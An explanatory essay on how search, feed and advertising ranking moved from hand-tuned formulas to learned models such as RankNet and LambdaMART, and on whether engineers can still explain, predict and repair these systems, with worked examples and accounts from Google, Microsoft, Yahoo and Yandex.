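# From hand-tuned rules to learned models in search, feeds and advertising: what engineers still understand

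## How a ranking system works and what it means to understand one

A ranking system is software that selects items (web pages, posts, videos, advertisements) and puts them in order for a user. Search engines, social feeds and advertising platforms all use ranking systems. Engineers once wrote the scoring rules and tuned the constants by hand, but most of these systems now rely on models whose parameters an algorithm sets from data. Whether a company still understands its product after this change depends on what happens between a user's request and the finished list, and on what counts as understanding it.

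### From billions of pages to ten

Scoring every item in detail for every request would take too much computation, so ranking systems work in stages. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on recommender systems, describes the three usual stages. Retrieval, also called candidate generation, uses methods that need little computation to select a small subset from billions of items. Ranking scores that subset with more elaborate models. Re-ranking then adjusts the list for aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue.

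Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president of search, gave rough counts for the company's web search when he testified in the US government's antitrust case against it (United States District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24*, 2023). He described an index of hundreds of billions of documents. Millions of them may match a typical query, and retrieval returns tens of thousands. A lightweight score cuts these to several hundred, Google's best scoring functions rank those in detail, and the user sees ten. A page may be missing from the results because of its detailed score, but it may also never have entered the index, or retrieval may not have returned it.

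Some companies have begun to merge the stages. *Gryphon-v2* (Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues, 2026) reports that one learned model at Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a preliminary ranker and a final ranker, and that the number of active users rose by 1.41%. The model is generative, meaning that it produces codes that identify songs instead of only scoring a list that another component supplies. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), companies more commonly use generative models for retrieval alone and leave the ranking to a separate model.

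### Signals, ratings, clicks and experiments

The scoring stages work on signals, which are numbers that describe an item, a query or a user. Nayak testified that Google uses several hundred. The most basic ones come from the words on a page and their position. Links from other pages supply more, because link text tends to describe the page it points to. Some signals matter only for some queries. A person looking up a sports team wants this morning's pages, but a turkey recipe from ten years ago may be better than one from today. Google therefore has to measure freshness and also decide when it counts.

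Google uses about 16,000 human raters, who follow a public 160-page guideline, to judge the quality of the resulting order. Their ratings feed a score from 0 to 100. According to Nayak, removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, describes a typical task, in which raters see two sets of results for a few hundred queries, one from the current system and one from a proposed change. Sullivan explains that a rating does not directly move the rated page up or down. Ratings can still affect the order indirectly, because Nayak testified that Google also trains some of its ranking models on them.

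Click logs are far more plentiful than ratings but harder to interpret. People click on sensational headlines that they would not call good results, and Nayak said that small improvements in page quality tend to make the click figures look worse. Clicks also depend on a link's position. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes of an interview for the same case, Nayak recalled an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked it. For the query "currency conversion", a reasonable link in first place may be no better than the one below it, but it draws clicks because it is first, and a system that rewarded those clicks would keep it there. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data from which it, or another system, later learns. A Google engineer devised a version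 of the signal that accounted for position.

Before a change reaches everyone, engineers usually run an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions of a system and compares outcomes. According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, a new feature first goes to a small share of people, usually 0.1%, and analysts compare them with a control group on measures such as clicks, abandoned searches and the time before a click. In 2023 the company ran 16,871 live experiments and 719,326 quality tests with raters, and launched 4,781 changes. Such testing is needed because even experienced engineers can't tell from the formula alone which changes will help.

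Supervised learning turns the same kind of judgment into a scoring rule. Each training example pairs a query and a document with a label, such as "relevant" or "not relevant". The signals become the model's inputs, which engineers call features. An algorithm repeatedly compares the model's scores with the labels and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Stanford NLP's *A simple example of machine learned scoring* uses two features, the similarity between query and document and how close together the query's words appear in the text. The algorithm looks for the line that best separates relevant pairs from the rest. With a rich enough set of examples, nobody needs to tune the score by hand, but experts have to judge the examples and keep them representative.

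### Three pages and two signals

A small invented case makes the difference concrete. A user searches for how to mend a bicycle puncture, and three pages reach the scoring stage: a cycling club's repair guide (A), a magazine article (B), and a thin page from a content farm, a site that mass-produces articles to catch search traffic (C). The system has two signals for each page, the match between its text and the query, from 0 to 1, and the number of other sites that link to it. An engineer writes this formula:

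score = 0.6 × match + 0.4 × σ((links − 50) / 10), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The engineer has set its threshold, the point where the curve reaches one half, at 50 links. Adding a link barely changes the value of σ when the number of links is far below or far above the threshold.

The alternative is a very small neural network. Write x for the number of links divided by 100. The network computes two intermediate values and combines them:

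u = max(0, 2.1 × match + 0.8x − 1.2)

v = max(0, 1.5x − 1.1 × match − 0.3)

score = 1.4u − 0.9v

Suppose an algorithm has set these eight numbers using raters' labels. The two methods score on different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Page | Match | Links | Hand-set score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, club guide | 0.9 | 30 | 0.59 | 1.30 |
| B, magazine article | 0.6 | 70 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
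| C, content farm | 0.4 | 200 | 0.64 | −0.30 |

With the hand-set formula, an engineer can immediately explain why the content farm (C) beats the club guide (A). C gets 0.40 from its links and 0.24 from its text, while A gets 0.05 and 0.54. Cutting the link weight from 0.4 to 0.2 fixes the problem, and the engineer can calculate by hand, before running the code, that A will score 0.56, B 0.54 and C 0.44. To find out how the new weight would affect millions of other queries, the engineer needs raters or an A/B test.

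The learned model ranks the pages correctly without any rule against content farms. Its value v becomes positive only when a page has many links relative to how well it matches, and a positive v lowers the page's score. An engineer can work this out from the model's eight numbers, but nobody can read many millions of numbers in the same way.

Even here, changes are harder to reason about. One more link raises A's score and lowers B's and C's. (Google's engineers design their signals to prevent this. The U.S. Department of Justice's notes describe each signal's effect on ranking as monotonic, meaning it always pushes in one direction.) If the engineer decides links matter too much and halves both link coefficients, C's score rises from −0.30 to −0.07, because the penalty shrinks by more than the reward. To fix a problem like this, engineers usually change the training examples and train again,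 which may change all eight numbers.

A fourth page, a short official notice from a national cycling body, is unlike the other three. It has a match of 0.4 and 2,000 links. The learned model scores it −4.4, far below the content farm. If the training examples included no such page, the training error could not have revealed this problem. The hand-set formula also fails to rank the notice above the content farm, giving both 0.64. But its author knew from the start that no number of links could change any page's score by more than 0.4.

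### Four tests of understanding

The example contains four separate questions, and each can serve as a test.

1. Can engineers explain one result, by saying which signals put this page above that one?
2. Can they predict the effect of a change, at least its direction and rough size, before an experiment measures it?
3. Can they find and repair a fault once someone has noticed it?
4. Can they foresee behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, such as a new kind of page or a new trick by advertisers?

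Machine learning researchers have no agreed definition of understanding a model, but they have moved towards practical tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, separate local understanding, the reasons for one decision, from global understanding, the patterns a model follows in general. They propose asking people to predict a model's output for a given input, or to say what would have to change to produce a different output. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor guesses a model's answer to an altered question, first without an explanation of the model's original answer and then with one. The explanation counts as useful only if it improves the guesses.

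Doshi-Velez and Kim also doubt that every system needs explaining, and they list ad servers among those that don't. In their view, a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences or if people already trust it after long use. They think explanation is needed when the stated objective leaves out part of what people want. This is often true of ranking, since clicks are an incomplete measure of a good result.

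People can be good at predicting what a model will do and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. Yet in the first experiment, people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct the model when it badly overpriced two odd apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. This gap nearly disappeared when the researchers pointed out the odd cases, so the likely cause is too much information at once. The participants were laypeople, so the result may not fully apply to engineers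 debugging a search engine, but it is evidence against assuming that a readable model makes faults easy to spot.

Search is the clearest case of engineers passing the third test, repair, after failing the fourth, foresight. Google's hand-written ranking functions went wrong "reliably", in Nayak's word, and engineers then traced the cause. For example, Google used links as one signal of quality, but advertisers built content farms, large sites of useless pages, to exploit search traffic. Engineers had to develop new signals in response.

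### One engineer and the whole company

It also matters who takes the test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) describes Hyung-Jin Kim as the founder of Google's page-quality team and a longtime developer of Navboost, a signal that Google builds from clicks. Yet Kim knew little about the details of eDeepRank, a newer system that tries to break the output of language models into more transparent parts. A company passes a test if someone it can call on passes it in time to act, so Kim's limited knowledge does not show that Google fails to understand eDeepRank.

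Tools help more people gain that ability. During the January interview, Nayak typed a query and opened an internal debugging window that listed the ten results with a score for every top-level signal. An engineer who hadn't helped write the formula could start to explain a result from that table. A team can also lose understanding while the software stays the same, if the people who knew why a constant has its value leave without writing down the reason.

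### Between hand-tuned and learned

In Kim's account, the two kinds of system overlap. At one extreme, engineers look at the data and pick a curve's mid-point themselves, like the 50 links in the example. For most signals, though, they run a regression, a statistical procedure that finds the constants that best fit page content, clicks and rater labels. Kim counts these signals as hand-crafted too. Stanford NLP's *Result ranking by machine learning*, from a 2008 textbook, describes a larger role for machine learning. Algorithms were by then very good at choosing the weights in a sum of signals, but people still chose how to rescale each signal, for instance by taking the logarithm of a word count. The social network X announced in January 2026 that it had gone further, removing "every single hand-engineered feature" and most heuristics from the system behind its feed, PPC Land's *X's algorithm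 source code drops* reports. Lipkina and colleagues write that even the Yandex Music model that replaced a whole pipeline orders songs by a sum with fixed weights.

Some steps along this scale reduce engineers' understanding more than others. If a regression moves the threshold in the puncture example from 50 links to 63, an engineer can still explain every score and still knows that links can never lower a page's score. That knowledge comes from the shape of the formula, so the engineer loses it when an algorithm is free to choose the shape as well.

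People who build and study these systems disagree about how much that loss matters. Google's search engineers long held that a company should write its ranking functions by hand, so that it can trace a failure to its cause and fix it. Engineers at Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex let algorithms set the scoring function because they believed that people cannot tune so many signals well and that careful measurement gives enough control. Others argue that whoever knows the training process (the data, objective, architecture and optimisation procedure) understands the system in the way that matters, even if nobody can read the function it produced. A more pessimistic view is that engineers can understand each part and still not understand the whole system, because of feedback loops and entanglement, where changing one input alters the effect of the others.

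## Google's case for writing its search ranking by hand

When Amit Singhal joined Google in 2000, he rewrote all of the ranking code that co-founder Sergey Brin had written, according to *Peeking Into the World Of Google's Algorithm Changes*, Search Engine Land's report on a talk Singhal gave in 2012. Singhal stayed in charge of ranking until February 2016, and for most of that time engineers wrote the main formula by hand, even though Google used machine learning widely. *Online Machine Learning Testing == Extreme Testing* (Icev, 2008), a post on Google's testing blog, lists questions that the company tried to answer by learning from data, including which ad a user would click and whether a search result was relevant.

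Google's engineers wrote the ranking formula by hand, but apart from legal and policy cases such as malware, they didn't move a page up or down for a particular query. Singhal (2008), in *Introduction to Google Ranking*, gave "no manual intervention" as one of Google's principles. He reasoned that a bad result usually points to a weakness that many queries share, so engineers changed the formula, which reordered the results of every query the change affected. He also claimed that Google's engineers "understand exactly why a page was ranked the way it was", and he credited the system's simplicity with letting the team work quickly, at about ten ranking changes a week.

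The New York Times described two such repairs in 2007. A search for "French Revolution" had returned pages about that year's French presidential election, whose candidates were discussing revolutions in policy, so engineers gave more weight to pages that contained the two words as a phrase. A search for "teak patio Palo Alto" had missed a local shop called the Teak Patio, so Singhal's group wrote a new formula for queries about hometown shops. Greg Linden, founder of the news site Findory, quoted both cases in *The perils of tweaking Google by hand* (2007). They surprised him because he had assumed that Google's ranking already tuned itself.

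The engineers who wrote Google's ranking rules could explain a result much better than they could predict one, judging by Daniel Loreto's account in The Stack Overflow Podcast's *How AI apps are like Google Search*. Loreto worked on Google Search in 2005 and 2006. He said an engineer could add a parameter to the address of a results page to see, under each result, its scores and the steps that had put it there. But he remembered the system's behaviour as "very hard to predict" from the code. To find out what a change would do, engineers ran the old and new versions on a large number of queries and compared the results.

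### The position under oath

Pandu Nayak, who joined Google in November 2004 and later ran the ranking team, gave the fullest first-hand account in his October 2023 testimony to the United States District Court for the District of Columbia. He said that search made little use of machine learning in his first decade there because of a "deeply philosophical position" that engineers had to understand in detail how their systems worked. When something went wrong, they wanted to find the cause in the system and fix it.

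Nayak added that even in those years Google "ventured into forms of machine learning" that set some of the formula's parameters. He thought the systems remained understandable because people still chose the functions. Google began to use machine learning much more in 2015.

Nayak testified for Google, whose lawyers wanted to show that the quality of its search depends on much more than the volume of its click data, and a history of careful engineering supported that argument. But Singhal had made nearly the same claim about understanding in 2008, long before the lawsuit, so Google probably didn't invent the position for the trial.

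### What Norvig told Rajaraman

The best-known account of Google's choice is second-hand. In May 2008 the entrepreneur Anand Rajaraman blogged about a conversation with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, and *Machines versus humans at Google* (Linden, 2008) quoted the post at length. Google's formula combined about 200 signals. The company also had huge amounts of ratings and usage data, which made ranking look like an ideal problem for supervised learning. Google kept the hand-tuned formula even though, according to Norvig, its best learned model was by then as good, and sometimes better, on the metrics the company used to judge results.

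Norvig suggested two reasons for writing the formula by hand. Rajaraman called the first hubris: the experts who had built the formula believed they could do better than a learned model. The second was a worry that a learned model might make catastrophic errors on searches very different from its training data. The search team thought the hand-made formula less prone to such errors. In a passage that KDnuggets' *New Poll* (2008) reprinted, Rajaraman asked whether anyone could trust a learned model to fly an aeroplane if Google wouldn't trust one to rank pages.

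The experts' confidence is the weaker reason, because Google had already tested it with its metrics, and the hand-written formula had at best matched the learned model. The experts could still be right if they saw something the metrics missed. Nikhil Dandekar argues in *When to use a machine learned vs. score-based search ranker*, published in Towards Data Science, that search has no obvious number to maximise. A badly chosen one harms a learned model more, he argues, because people who build a score by hand also use their own judgement of what makes a good result.

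Norvig's worry about strange queries was about foreseeing a model's failures, while the reason Nayak gave in court was about fixing them. A model could behave well on unfamiliar queries and still be impossible to debug, or the reverse, so the two arguments have to be judged separately.

### The argument from repair

Nayak's argument has three premises:

1. A search engine will certainly fail on some queries.
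2. To repair a failure, engineers must locate its cause.
3. Learned models hide the causes of their failures.

Therefore a company that wants to keep repairing its search engine should write the ranking functions by hand.

Few people would dispute the first premise, that a search engine will sometimes return poor results. Singhal wrote in 2010 that lousy results happen "all the time", and that at least 20% of each day's queries were ones Google had never seen before. Matt Cutts, who worked on web spam at Google, considered some poor results inevitable with hundreds of millions of queries a day, and wrote in *Five things you didn't know about Google's search* that "We can dissect them." But learned models fail too, and users are affected by both how often a system fails and how long each repair takes. Suppose a formula develops 100 serious faults a year and engineers fix each in two days,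 while a learned model develops 40 that take ten days each. Users would face 200 fault-days from the formula and 400 from the model. If the model had only 10 faults a year, it would cause 100 fault-days, half as many as the formula. Singhal's posts contain no such figures, so the premise alone can't settle the choice.

The second premise is only partly true, because retraining on new examples can remove a problem without anyone learning what caused it. Dandekar lists such retraining among the usual remedies, along with better features and different training settings. All of these take time, whereas an engineer can adjust a hand-made score and release the fix quickly.

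Linden went further and proposed automating the diagnosis. His imagined search engine would vary a few results on every query and record the cases where users clicked more than it had predicted. If a shop in Palo Alto and another in Seattle both drew unexpectedly many clicks, the software would group the two queries as local shopping, test a rule that favours local businesses, and keep the rule if it worked. Users would get the same broad repair that Singhal's group wrote by hand for the Teak Patio. Linden's proposal was only a sketch. Cutts replied beneath the post that machine learning was important at Google but that engineers were still needed to improve the system. Knowing the cause of a problem also tells the engineer how far the fix should reach, which retraining does not.

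Google's own machine learning staff offer first-hand support for the third premise. Simon Tong worked on Seti, a learning system that many Google teams used to classify data, often with a billion or more training examples. Although he had every reason to promote the technology, Tong (2010) wrote in *Lessons learned developing a practical large scale machine learning system* that machine learning typically adds "complexity, opacity and unpredictability". Still, the premise is too broad. By Nayak's account, Google's engineers learned some parameters from data and could still trace failures. Letting an algorithm choose the shape of the function hides the causes of failures, and sheer size may hide them too.

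Hand-written systems can also become hard to understand as they grow. Linden warned that hundreds or thousands of hand-coded rules start to interact unpredictably, until nobody can tell whether to adjust the new rule, adjust an old one or delete a redundant one. Dandekar estimates that even a good engineer might need months to understand the reasoning behind a complex hand-tuned ranker, and the problem usually gets worse as the system ages. Udi Manber, who led search quality at Google, said in a 2007 interview, which Linden also quoted, that some projects existed only to reduce complexity. A team might spend two months on a simpler component that performed no better than the old one, and Google would count that as a big win. The case for writing the ranking by hand therefore depends on continual work to keep the formula readable.

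The case also depends on a fourth premise, that the learned model isn't much better. Tong said his team usually advised others against using Seti when they expected only a small improvement, because the effort of maintaining and diagnosing a live learning system could go into something else. By this rule Google's decision in 2008 looks sensible, whether or not hubris played a part, because the learned ranker was about as good as the formula and adopting it would have left the engineers unable to trace failures. The balance had changed by 2015, when Google launched RankBrain, a neural network that Nayak called the biggest single improvement to search he could remember.

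### Unfamiliar queries

In the passage that Linden quotes, Rajaraman reports the fear of catastrophic errors but gives no example of a learned ranker failing in this way. The reasoning behind the fear is sound enough, since the learned model in the puncture example gave the official notice a very low score. A fifth of each day's queries were new to Google, so such a weakness would have had many chances to appear. But most new queries are probably new wordings of ordinary requests, and their signals may closely resemble those in a model's training data.

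Later evidence mostly goes against the search team's view in 2008. Nayak testified that Google's language models brought their largest gains on rare and complex queries, where there are few clicks to learn from. This doesn't quite refute the team, because the later models had learned from large amounts of text and could relate a strange query to familiar ones, while the 2008 model had about 200 signals to work with. An average gain on rare queries could also hide a few terrible results.

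The formula could also produce surprises. The "French Revolution" results went wrong when an election filled the web with new pages that used the same two words. And "catastrophic" may not be the right word for web search. *Why robustness is key to deploying AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists web search among the best uses for machine learning, because fresh data keeps updating the model and no single decision carries high stakes. Microsoft evidently found the risk acceptable, since Dandekar says its search engine Bing was using learned ranking by 2009.

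One reply to Norvig's worry is that testing would have caught such errors, and Google did test a lot. In the process Singhal described in 2012, engineers revised a change after the raters' comparison to improve results for the queries that had got worse. Google then gave the new version to about 1% of searchers, and an independent analyst prepared the statistics for a meeting that decided whether to launch it. Google ran around 20,000 experiments in 2011 and launched 525 changes.

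Averages from tests like these can easily miss rare but severe failures, though. Suppose a learned ranker fails badly on one query in 10,000. A rater test with 500 queries has a 95% chance of including none of the failures (0.9999 to the power of 500 is about 0.95). At 200 million searches a day, users would see 20,000 failures daily. A live test on 1% of that traffic would include about 200 failures among two million searches, too few to noticeably change the average click figures. So the learned model's good score on Google's metrics could not have reassured the search team about such failures.

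Engineers could have tested the learned ranker more directly by running it and the formula on the same live queries, showing users only the formula's results, and asking raters to inspect the cases where the two disagreed most. Loreto's team already compared versions query by query for ordinary changes, and KDnuggets reported that Google was running its learned ranker in parallel with the formula. The comparison would have included new queries every day. It couldn't have ruled out every future error, but it would have given engineers a list of actual failures in place of a general fear. Rajaraman, as quoted, doesn't mention whether anyone tried it.

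Some errors get past testing anyway. Loreto recalled a colleague's change to image search that promoted pictures with more clicks. It mostly worked, but after the rollout the team learned that users also click on a picture because it looks out of place, such as a hot dog among pictures of dogs (an example Loreto made up). Those clicks pushed the wrong picture higher, and somebody had to work out the cause. Better testing therefore answers Norvig's worry more fully than it answers Nayak's argument, because a test may show engineers that a result is bad without showing them how to fix it.

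### The change of leadership in 2016

Singhal retired on February 26, 2016, and John Giannandrea, who led Google's work on artificial intelligence, took over search. Engadget's *Google's new head of search is an AI research leader* (2016) reported that Google folded its research division into search at the same time. The handover could be read as a victory for machine learning. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reported that Singhal had approved RankBrain but hesitated to use machine learning more widely in search, because it could be unpredictable and its workings were hard to see.

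That report is second-hand and names no source for Singhal's view. His posts of 2008 and 2010 defend simplicity without mentioning machine learning, so his personal opposition is less well documented than the team's general position. Nayak dates the change to 2015, when Singhal was still in charge, which suggests that Google did not have to replace him before it could change course. When he left, MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves* predicted that machine learning would spread through search gradually.

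Gary Illyes, who often answers website owners' questions for Google, made the same argument about repair after him. In March 2017 Illyes told a conference that he didn't expect machine learning to take over most of the ranking algorithms, because it was too hard to debug. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Machine Learning Won't Take Over The Google Algorithm* (2017) reported the remark and noted that he had said the same in October 2016.

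Nikola Todorovic, a director of engineering at Google Search, was still making a version of this argument in 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares Insight On Black Box AI Models In Search* reports that he said Google couldn't apply machine learning across search all at once because engineers don't always understand what happens inside a complex model. One of the first places Google used it was SafeSearch, the filter for explicit content, where a separate model could produce a single signal, such as how explicit an image was. Engineers could revise that model without disturbing the main ranking, and if the signal was wrong, they knew which component to repair.

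## The case for learned ranking at Microsoft, Yahoo and Yandex

Microsoft used a neural network to rank web pages ten years before Google launched RankBrain. Ken Moss, who ran Bing's forerunner, MSN Search, announced the new ranker in a June 2005 post, quoted in Greg Linden's *MSN Search and Learning to Rank* (2005). Moss said the ranker gave more relevant results and, perhaps more importantly, let his engineers improve the ranking faster.

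Microsoft's neural network replaced a ranker called the Flying Dutchman, which was already a learned model. *RankNet*, a retrospective by Microsoft researcher Chris Burges, explains that the older system could learn only linear functions (weighted sums of the features) and needed several days on a cluster of machines. The neural network took a couple of hours on one machine. An engineer could have read the old model's weights one by one, but in the new model the algorithm also determined the shape of the function.

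### Why let the data set the order

The engineers behind these systems treated ranking as a problem of predicting human judges' ratings, which a company can collect by the hundred thousand.

The number of signals made learned ranking attractive. Traditional ranking functions used so few, such as how often a query word appears in a document and how long the document is, that people could easily tune the weights by hand, according to lecture slides for Stanford's *Introduction to Information Retrieval*. Burges reports in *Machine Learning for Industry* that Bing later computed several thousand features for each candidate page. Two hundred signals, roughly what Google had in 2008, form 19,900 pairs that might interact, and 3,000 features form about 4.5 million, which is too many for any team to consider by hand.

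Frédéric Dubut, a program manager at Bing, argues in Search Engine Journal's *How to Build Your Own Search Ranking Algorithm with Machine Learning* that a company that learns its ranking doesn't need an expert in every subject. He says a model that has learned what good football and baseball sites have in common can also recognise a good basketball site. Google feared almost the opposite, that a learned model would fail on unfamiliar queries. Both views can be right, because a new sport is unfamiliar to people but its websites have ordinary feature values, whereas the official notice in the puncture example had a combination of values that the training data lacked.

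Yandex, the Russian search company, needed machine learning because its rankings had to vary by region. A search for "wedding cake", for example, should return different shops in different cities. Segalovich (2010), in *Machine Learning In Search Quality*, called building a ranking for each region by hand very labour-intensive, especially as Yandex added many new features every month. With machine learning, the company could tune many regional models at the same time.

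Microsoft's researchers also had an answer to Google's argument about repair. In *Beyond PageRank* (2006), Richardson, Prakash and Brill trained a small neural network to estimate a page's general quality without using the query. Its rankings matched human judgments on 67.3% of pairs of pages, compared with 56.7% for PageRank, the link-based measure that Google had made famous, and 50% for guessing. The researchers argued that if spammers learned to manipulate one feature, retraining would reduce or remove its influence, so the search engine could respond quickly without anyone rewriting a formula.

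The comparison with PageRank is a little unfair to Google, which by then combined PageRank with many other signals. The argument about spam holds only if judges rate the spam pages. Richardson and colleagues drew their 28,000 judged queries from MSN's traffic in proportion to how often people typed them, so the training data could easily have missed spam aimed at rare queries.

### Scoring a list with NDCG

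To train a ranker, engineers need a number for the quality of a whole list. A common choice is NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. Judges grade each page from 0 (bad) to 4 (perfect), and the sum runs over the positions in the list:

DCG = Σ (2^grade − 1) / log₂(1 + position)

A page graded perfect is worth 15 points, and a page with grade 1 is worth one. A page gets full credit in first place, 63% in second and 50% in third. The sum of these discounted points is the DCG. Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG, which is 1 for a perfectly ordered list.

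Suppose judges give the club's puncture guide (A) a 3, the magazine article (B) a 2 and the content farm (C) a 0, so the pages are worth 7, 3 and 0 points. The hand-set formula ordered them B, C, A, for a DCG of 3 + 0 + 3.5 = 6.5. The best order, A, B, C, has a DCG of 7 + 1.89 + 0 = 8.89. The formula's NDCG is therefore 6.5 / 8.89, or 0.73.

An algorithm can't easily maximise NDCG directly. Training relies on gradients, which show how a small change in each page's score would affect the measure. A small change usually leaves the pages in the same order, so NDCG stays the same, but it jumps when two pages change places.

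### Pushing pages up and down

RankNet, the 2005 method from Burges, Shaked and colleagues, in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, avoids the problem by working on pairs. For each pair in which judges preferred page i to page j, it turns the difference between their scores into a probability that i belongs above j:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The loss for the pair is −ln P, which is small when the model confidently agrees with the judges. Its gradient acts like a force of size 1 − P that pushes the better page up and the worse page down by the same amount. (The general formula also has a constant for the steepness of the curve, set to 1 here.)

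RankNet weights a mistake near the bottom of a list as heavily as one at the top, where users look. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, by Burges, Ragno and Le, introduced LambdaRank, which multiplies each force by the amount NDCG would change if the two pages swapped places. The table starts from the hand-set scores of the three puncture pages: 0.59 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.64 for C.

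| Pair, better page first | P | Loss | RankNet force | NDCG change from a swap | LambdaRank force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.225 | 0.119 |
| A over C | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.103 | 0.053 |
| B over C | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.125 | 0.060 |

RankNet's three forces are nearly equal. With LambdaRank, the force between A and B is about twice as large as the others, because swapping those two would put the best page first. Adding up the forces on each page gives +0.172 for A, −0.059 for B and −0.113 for C.

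The researchers chose this scaling because it worked in experiments, and had no proof that it would lead to the best NDCG. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) describes how they tested a trained model by moving its weights slightly in random directions and checking whether NDCG ever rose. If NDCG falls in all of 459 random directions, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would improve it.

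### Fitting trees to the forces

LambdaMART keeps LambdaRank's forces but replaces the neural network with gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts pages into groups, called leaves, by comparing features with thresholds, and gives every page in a leaf the same number. Boosting adds up many such trees, fitting each new one to the errors left by the earlier ones. LambdaMART uses the forces as those errors. Training can start from an existing ranker's scores, including those of the hand-set formula.

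The simplest tree for these three pages has a single threshold. The algorithm tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split that makes the forces within each leaf most alike. Here, a threshold of 0.75 on the text match puts A in one leaf and B and C in the other. The algorithm then sets each leaf's value by dividing the total force in it by a measure of how quickly that force will weaken as the scores move (a step of Newton's method). For A this is 0.172 / 0.082 = 2.10, and for B and C it is −0.172 / 0.144 = −1.19. Finally, it multiplies both values by a learning rate, here 0.1, so that no single tree has too much influence.

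The finished tree adds 0.21 to the score of any page whose match is above 0.75 and subtracts 0.12 from the score of any other page. The scores become 0.80 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.52 for C, and NDCG rises from 0.73 to 1. The probability that A belongs above B is still only 0.55, so the next tree would push their scores further apart.

A split at 50 links would also sort the same three pages into the same two leaves with the same scores, because A has the fewest links. That tree would give pages with few links higher scores. More training data would normally break the tie, but real signals often rise and fall together, so an algorithm may use one where an engineer would have used the other. Engineers can rule out such splits with a monotonic constraint, which rejects any split that lowers the score as a given feature rises. Here, a constraint on links would leave only the split on text match.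 LightGBM, the boosting library that Microsoft Research released in 2017, offers this option.

### Three search engines adopt learned rankers

Microsoft's work, which began in 2004, produced three generations of ranker, ending with boosted trees. A team under Ofer Dekel made the trees about a hundred times faster to train than the neural networks. Burges later considered training speed the main technical lesson, because fast training allows more experiments and more data, which he thought mattered more in the end than the choice of algorithm. Search Engine Roundtable (2019) reported that in January 2019 two Bing employees guessed that machine learning made up over 90% of the core ranking algorithm, with LambdaMART at its centre. That November, Ray, Lauren and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Bing accelerates model training with LightGBM and Azure Machine Learning* that a single training run used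 more than 13 terabytes of data.

Yahoo trained its ranking functions on grades from professional editors, and its researchers had published their own boosted-tree method, GBRank, by 2008. Yandex followed in 2009 with MatrixNet. According to Yandex's *The film in which there was soil*, the company's early ranking had relied on matching words, users' choices and links, and combining more factors by hand had become too difficult. MatrixNet's trees are "oblivious", meaning every branch at a given depth uses the same feature and threshold, so engineers can store each tree as a simple table. Yandex also used MatrixNet to choose advertisements from 2011.

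Segalovich's slides show Yandex's ranking formula growing from 0.02 kilobytes, or about 20 characters, in 2006 to 120,000 kilobytes in 2010, six million times as large. To save computation, Yandex first used simpler scores to discard most pages, then ran up to a million trees on the few documents ranked highest.

### The Yahoo challenge of 2010

Yahoo held a public contest to test how much the new methods gained. Chapelle and Chang (2011), in *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, describe data with 36,251 queries, 883,000 documents and 700 features, split between a large American set and a smaller one from an Asian country. Yahoo took both sets from the data it used to train its own search engine, and hid the queries and the meaning of the features from competitors. A total of 1,055 teams registered.

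The organisers ranked the entries by expected reciprocal rank (ERR). This measure imagines a user who reads down the list and stops at the first satisfying page, and it averages one divided by the position of that page. The better a page's grade, the more likely the user is to stop there. The hand-set order of the puncture pages has an ERR of 0.31, against 0.49 for the best order. On the American data, Chapelle and Chang report these results:

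| Ranker | How it combines features | ERR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25F-SD | one strong text-match feature alone | 0.429 |
| RankSVM | learned weighted sum | 0.437 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 2,400 trees, ordinary regression | 0.462 |
| Winning entry, Microsoft | average of 12 models | 0.469 |

*Learning to Rank Using an Ensemble of Lambda-Gradient Models* (Burges, Svore and colleagues, 2011) describes the winning system, which combined eight LambdaMART models, two LambdaRank networks and two other boosted-tree models. The team trained ten versions of each LambdaMART model, each with nearly 3,000 trees, so the final score depended on well over 200,000 trees. They tried several ways of combining the 12 models, and a plain average did as well as any.

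All this raised ERR by only 1.4% over Yahoo's ordinary boosted trees, whose training used neither NDCG nor pairs of pages. Moving from a weighted sum to those trees had raised it by 5.8%. Chapelle and Chang had expected advanced ranking algorithms to help much more. They suggest that a sophisticated loss function matters mainly when the model is too simple to fit the data. If they are right, most of the improvement came from letting features interact freely, which also makes the function hard to read.

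The contest did not include a formula that experts had refined for years, like Google's. RankSVM is only a rough substitute for one, because it takes a simple weighted sum of the signals, while an engineer can apply a curve to each signal before adding it, as in the puncture formula. The result is strong evidence against simple weighted sums but weaker evidence against Google's formula, which, by Norvig's account, had roughly matched a learned model two years earlier.

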